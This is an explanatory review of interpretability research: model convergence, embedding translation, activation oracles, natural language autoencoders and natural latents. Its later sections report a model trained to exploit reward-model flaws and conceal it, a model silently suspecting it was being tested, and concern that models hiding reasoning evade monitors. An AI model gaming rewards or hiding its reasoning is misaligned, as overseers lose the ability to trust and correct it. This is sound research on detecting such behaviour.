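Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found evidence of convergence between the representations of 67 language models. They gave each model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and compared the representations from which the models predicted the word described. Models that named over 70% of the concepts correctly arranged them in similar ways, while those below 50% differed more from one another. Models whose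 arrangement was closer to that of Llama 3 70B also tended to do better on other tests of language and reasoning (correlation 0.83).

Llama's arrangement also resembled the human one. Its similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method of representing words. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, Llama's representations predicted their choice 52% of the time and FastText's 43%. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and no method could reach 100% because people don't always agree on this task.

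Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Large networks can get higher scores by chance, partly because researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the inputs so that they no longer corresponded between models. After this correction, CKA and other measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size. The overlap between nearest neighbours still rose, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar.

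The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the upward trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best score over many layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores exact distances, so it could rise because models agree on the order of similarities, rather than only locally.

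High similarity scores can also come from a shared architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Among the trained models, similarity was highest in the layers that process the input and on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.

Shared word statistics may explain some of the rest. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that related concepts formed clear clusters in three of them, but synonyms did so in only one. If representations depended mainly on meaning, synonyms should cluster at least as well as concepts that merely occur together, such as "doctor" and "hospital".

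Even so, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says researchers don't agree on what the models converge to. The results are compatible if models share a lot of structure, some of it from similar architectures and training text.

### Translating embeddings without matching texts

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole passage, and search systems use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. Two models' embeddings of the same passage can't be compared directly. The obvious way to translate between them is to embed many passages with both models and fit a map from one set of embeddings to the other, which requires access to both models or a set of matching pairs.

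In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learn to translate between two models' embeddings without needing both models to embed the same texts. They translate each model's embeddings into a shared representation and back out. Training rewards translations that resemble the target model's real embeddings and that return to their starting point when translated back.

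This can work if the two sets of embeddings have similar shapes. For example, if each model produces a large cluster of news reports, a smaller one of recipes, and a few poems far from both, one could match the clusters by size and position without knowing any of the texts. Jha and colleagues' translations were close to the target model's own embeddings, even for models with different architectures, sizes and training data. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses only linear maps.

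Jha and colleagues also describe a security risk. Someone who steals a database of embeddings, but has neither the original texts nor the model that embedded them, can translate the embeddings into the space of a familiar model and infer sensitive facts about the texts. The translation therefore preserves useful information about the texts, which is stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score alone.

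### What matching geometry leaves open

Two systems can have the same geometry without using a concept in the same way. One reason is that one shape may fit onto another in several ways. If four concepts lie at the corners of a square, rotating the square a quarter turn preserves every distance but matches each concept with the wrong one. Real embeddings are less symmetrical, but opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so swapping them might change few distances.

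Even when their representations are matched correctly, two systems can draw the boundary of a concept in different places. Suppose both put grapes, olives and cucumbers at the same three points on a line, but one system counts grapes and olives as fruit and the other counts only grapes. Every measure of similarity between their representations would give a perfect score, yet they would classify olives differently. Two systems could also agree on the boundary and still act differently on each side of it. For example, two people can agree on which mushrooms are poisonous, even though one wants to avoid poisoning anyone and the other wants to poison someone.

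A third problem is determining what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence does not settle this, and connects the difficulty to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a system enters the same internal state when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow in the dark. The state might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. A second system with the same state would have the same ambiguity.

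This ambiguity allowed the reporter to use "diamond" for convincing fakes as well as real diamonds. Two predictors trained on the same camera footage could converge perfectly even if neither distinguished a real diamond from a good fake. Testing whether they make this distinction would require a task in which it matters.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

When a model has a concept that people lack, there may be no human word to translate it into. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried teaching people such concepts from the chess version of AlphaZero, which plays better than any person.

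They looked for directions in the network's activations that separate the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it considered and rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for a chosen and a rejected line, a concept vector v should satisfy

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

in many positions. They then filtered the candidates. A concept had to be new relative to human games, and teachable, which meant that another network could learn it from example positions.

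Four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrate the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and tried to solve new ones, and all four improved. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Practice could also explain part of the gain, since all four players received the lessons and there was no comparison group.

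The players learned from moves rather than definitions, so better scores don't show that they acquired AlphaZero's concept. They may have found a simpler human idea that recommends the same moves in most of the test positions. (The argument about potemkin understanding applies here with the roles reversed, because a test that identifies a concept in one kind of mind may not do so in another.)

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn. Because their filter removed concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, the study shows that some of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable but not how many. Lessons are also easy to check in chess, since a stronger program can evaluate the student's moves. An overseer learning a concept from a model that might be deceptive would have no comparable way to check what it was taught.

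### Coining words for a model's concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words so that people can easily refer to new concepts they have learned. It argues that when a feature of a model roughly fits an existing word, the feature is a machine concept that overlaps with a human one, and using the human word hides the difference. A new word avoids this and can combine with other words in ordinary sentences.

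People can have a word for something without understanding it. The proposal therefore favours concepts just beyond what people already know that they could learn with help, and gives AlphaZero's chess concepts as an example.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tests the idea on language models. Researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and collect responses that show some quality, such as brevity or flattery. They then put the word in the prompts and adjust only its embedding e to minimise

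−Σ log P(response | prompt with the new word; e).

Training changes only the word's representation and leaves the model's other parameters fixed, so it has to find a point in the model's existing space of word meanings that produces the desired behaviour. A user can then put the word in new requests or ask the model what the word means. Researchers trained one word on incorrect answers, and one model's explanation was that it refers to answers that lack completeness, coherence or meaning.

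To check such an explanation, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word. If the model's responses show the same quality, the explanation has captured something that affects the model's behaviour. But an explanation can pass this test and still mean little to people or give them the wrong idea. Some synonyms that models gave for new words seemed unrelated to a human reader, yet produced similar behaviour when the researchers used them in prompts.

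The researchers also choose the examples from which the model learns the word. The method is useful for a concept they can already recognise, or one they have found by other means, as with AlphaZero, but it doesn't help them discover a distinction that nobody has thought to collect examples of.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question as input and answers in words. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) build one in *Activation Oracles* by training a low-rank add-on to a copy of the model they want to study. The activations go into reserved positions in the oracle's prompt, in place of words.

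Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about an instruction the original model had received. In others, it does yes-or-no classification or predicts the words before or after the point where the activations came from. Training took only 10 hours on a single H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. They also used the oracles, without retraining them, on fine-tuned versions of the original models.

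An oracle can answer more varied questions than a probe, but training it still requires correct answers. Researchers have these only for facts they can establish some other way, so they have to hope the oracle generalises to questions about a model's hidden beliefs. Training a reporter on the cases people understand has the same problem.

High accuracy on test questions can also be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the text from the activations and uses it to answer. Suppose the text mentions Paris and the question is which country the model is thinking about. The oracle can recover "Paris" and answer "France", whether or not the model had made that connection. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator because it works out what a reader of the text would conclude.

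Free-form answers are even harder to score. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that researchers who tried published oracles on safety tasks found about half of the answers too generic to check. Another group reduced invented answers by sampling several answers per question and keeping only those that agreed often enough. This helps with random errors but would not remove a mistake the oracle makes every time.

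An oracle can also miss a concept that an activation represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention deception, like a probe's failure to detect it, therefore doesn't show that deception is absent from the activations.

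### Learning to describe activations by reconstructing them

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for correct answers. Their method trains two copies of a model together. A verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a description of it in up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

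‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean).

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the error is 0.15, the result is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A method that ignored the description and always guessed the mean would get 0.

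This method comes close to carrying out a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge, in which a reporter is rewarded for helping a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. The objection to that proposal was that the reporter could answer in code. That danger is real, because in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely prevented this by first training both models on examples from Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and described what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. After this step alone, the models explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and the main training raised that to between 60% and 80%. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far.

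To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. A code that depended on exact wording should have stopped working, but reconstruction became only slightly worse. They still expect that enough further training would produce a code.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

Some of the verbaliser's claims are about the text the model was reading, so researchers can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser made false claims at a substantial rate, and that this rate did not fall during training. Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and true claims were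 more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to verify, since nobody can look up the answer. One test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. When they added enough of it, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This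 worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

That edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it might have made that word more likely to appear without changing any plan. A second experiment ruled out this explanation. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit did not mention any number.

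Descriptions can also lead researchers to evidence they can confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, on little evidence, that the user's first language was not English, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

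The researchers then used descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. This method flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Making the scenarios more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

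The percentages mean little because they depend on how many tokens are sampled. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, sampling 50 per response would flag about 5% of responses. The method can also miss obvious cases. In one scenario, it found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

In a more demanding trial, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved strangely. Developers had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The agent could discover this motive using only the descriptions and conversations with the model, without access to the training data. Descriptions of a later layer, however, mentioned some of the odd behaviours but not the reward models behind them.

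None of this establishes that the verbaliser is a direct translator. It is a capable language model, so it might infer things from an activation that the original model had not inferred. It also began by imitating Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking, so a plausible description might partly reflect those guesses. Experiments that change the model's behaviour are the best evidence against these possibilities, but they cover only a few claims. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

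Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could be used for safety sooner. One reason is a concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is already much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems this way.

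### When a translation must exist

These experiments show that some translations work, but not which concepts we should expect to be translatable. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study this question mathematically for two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different latent variables, which are quantities inferred rather than observed directly. They ask when one agent's latent variable must be computable from the other's.

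Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Everything the two parts have in common goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy:** each part contains all the information about Λ. In the simplest version, one can work out Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

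Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, with X₁ and X₂ as the detailed states of two large, well-separated regions. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region provide no further information about those in the other.

To see why translation is possible, suppose Ana has a latent variable A that meets the redundancy condition, so A = f(X₁) = g(X₂). Ben has a latent variable B that meets the mediation condition. Given B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) must be independent too. But both are equal to A, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Once B is known, A is therefore fixed, so it can be computed from B. In terms of information,

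H(A | B) = I(f(X₁); g(X₂) | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) = 0,

where H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. If mediation holds only approximately, the right-hand side is small instead of zero, and little uncertainty remains. If both variables meet both conditions, each can be computed from the other. Wentworth and Lorell argue that, without further assumptions, natural latents are the only ones for which translation is guaranteed.

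An example with two coins shows how the guarantee can hold or fail. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone picks one at random and flips it 200 times. Let X₁ be the first 100 flips and X₂ the rest. Ana's latent variable is which coin it is. Given the coin, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and counting the heads in either one identifies the coin with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error. Ben, who has never thought about types of coin, makes the same predictions by treating X₂ as depending on X₁, so his latent variable is all of X₁. Counting the heads in X₁ still recovers Ana's variable from his.

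Now suppose there are only two flips, so X₁ and X₂ are single results. The coin still meets the mediation condition, but one flip identifies it only 80% of the time, so redundancy fails. Ben can predict the flips just as well as Ana by treating the first as fair and the second as matching it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). His latent variable is the first result, which can't identify the coin with certainty. Ana and Ben agree on the probability of every outcome, but his variable can't be translated into hers.

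The theorem requires the agents to make the same predictions, but a person and a predictor that understands the vault better do not. Even when agents agree, the natural latent may not be the one people care about. Let X₁ and X₂ be two frames of the vault's video. Either frame shows whether a diamond appears in the video, but if a thief may have hacked the camera, neither reveals whether the diamond is really there, so its presence fails the redundancy condition.
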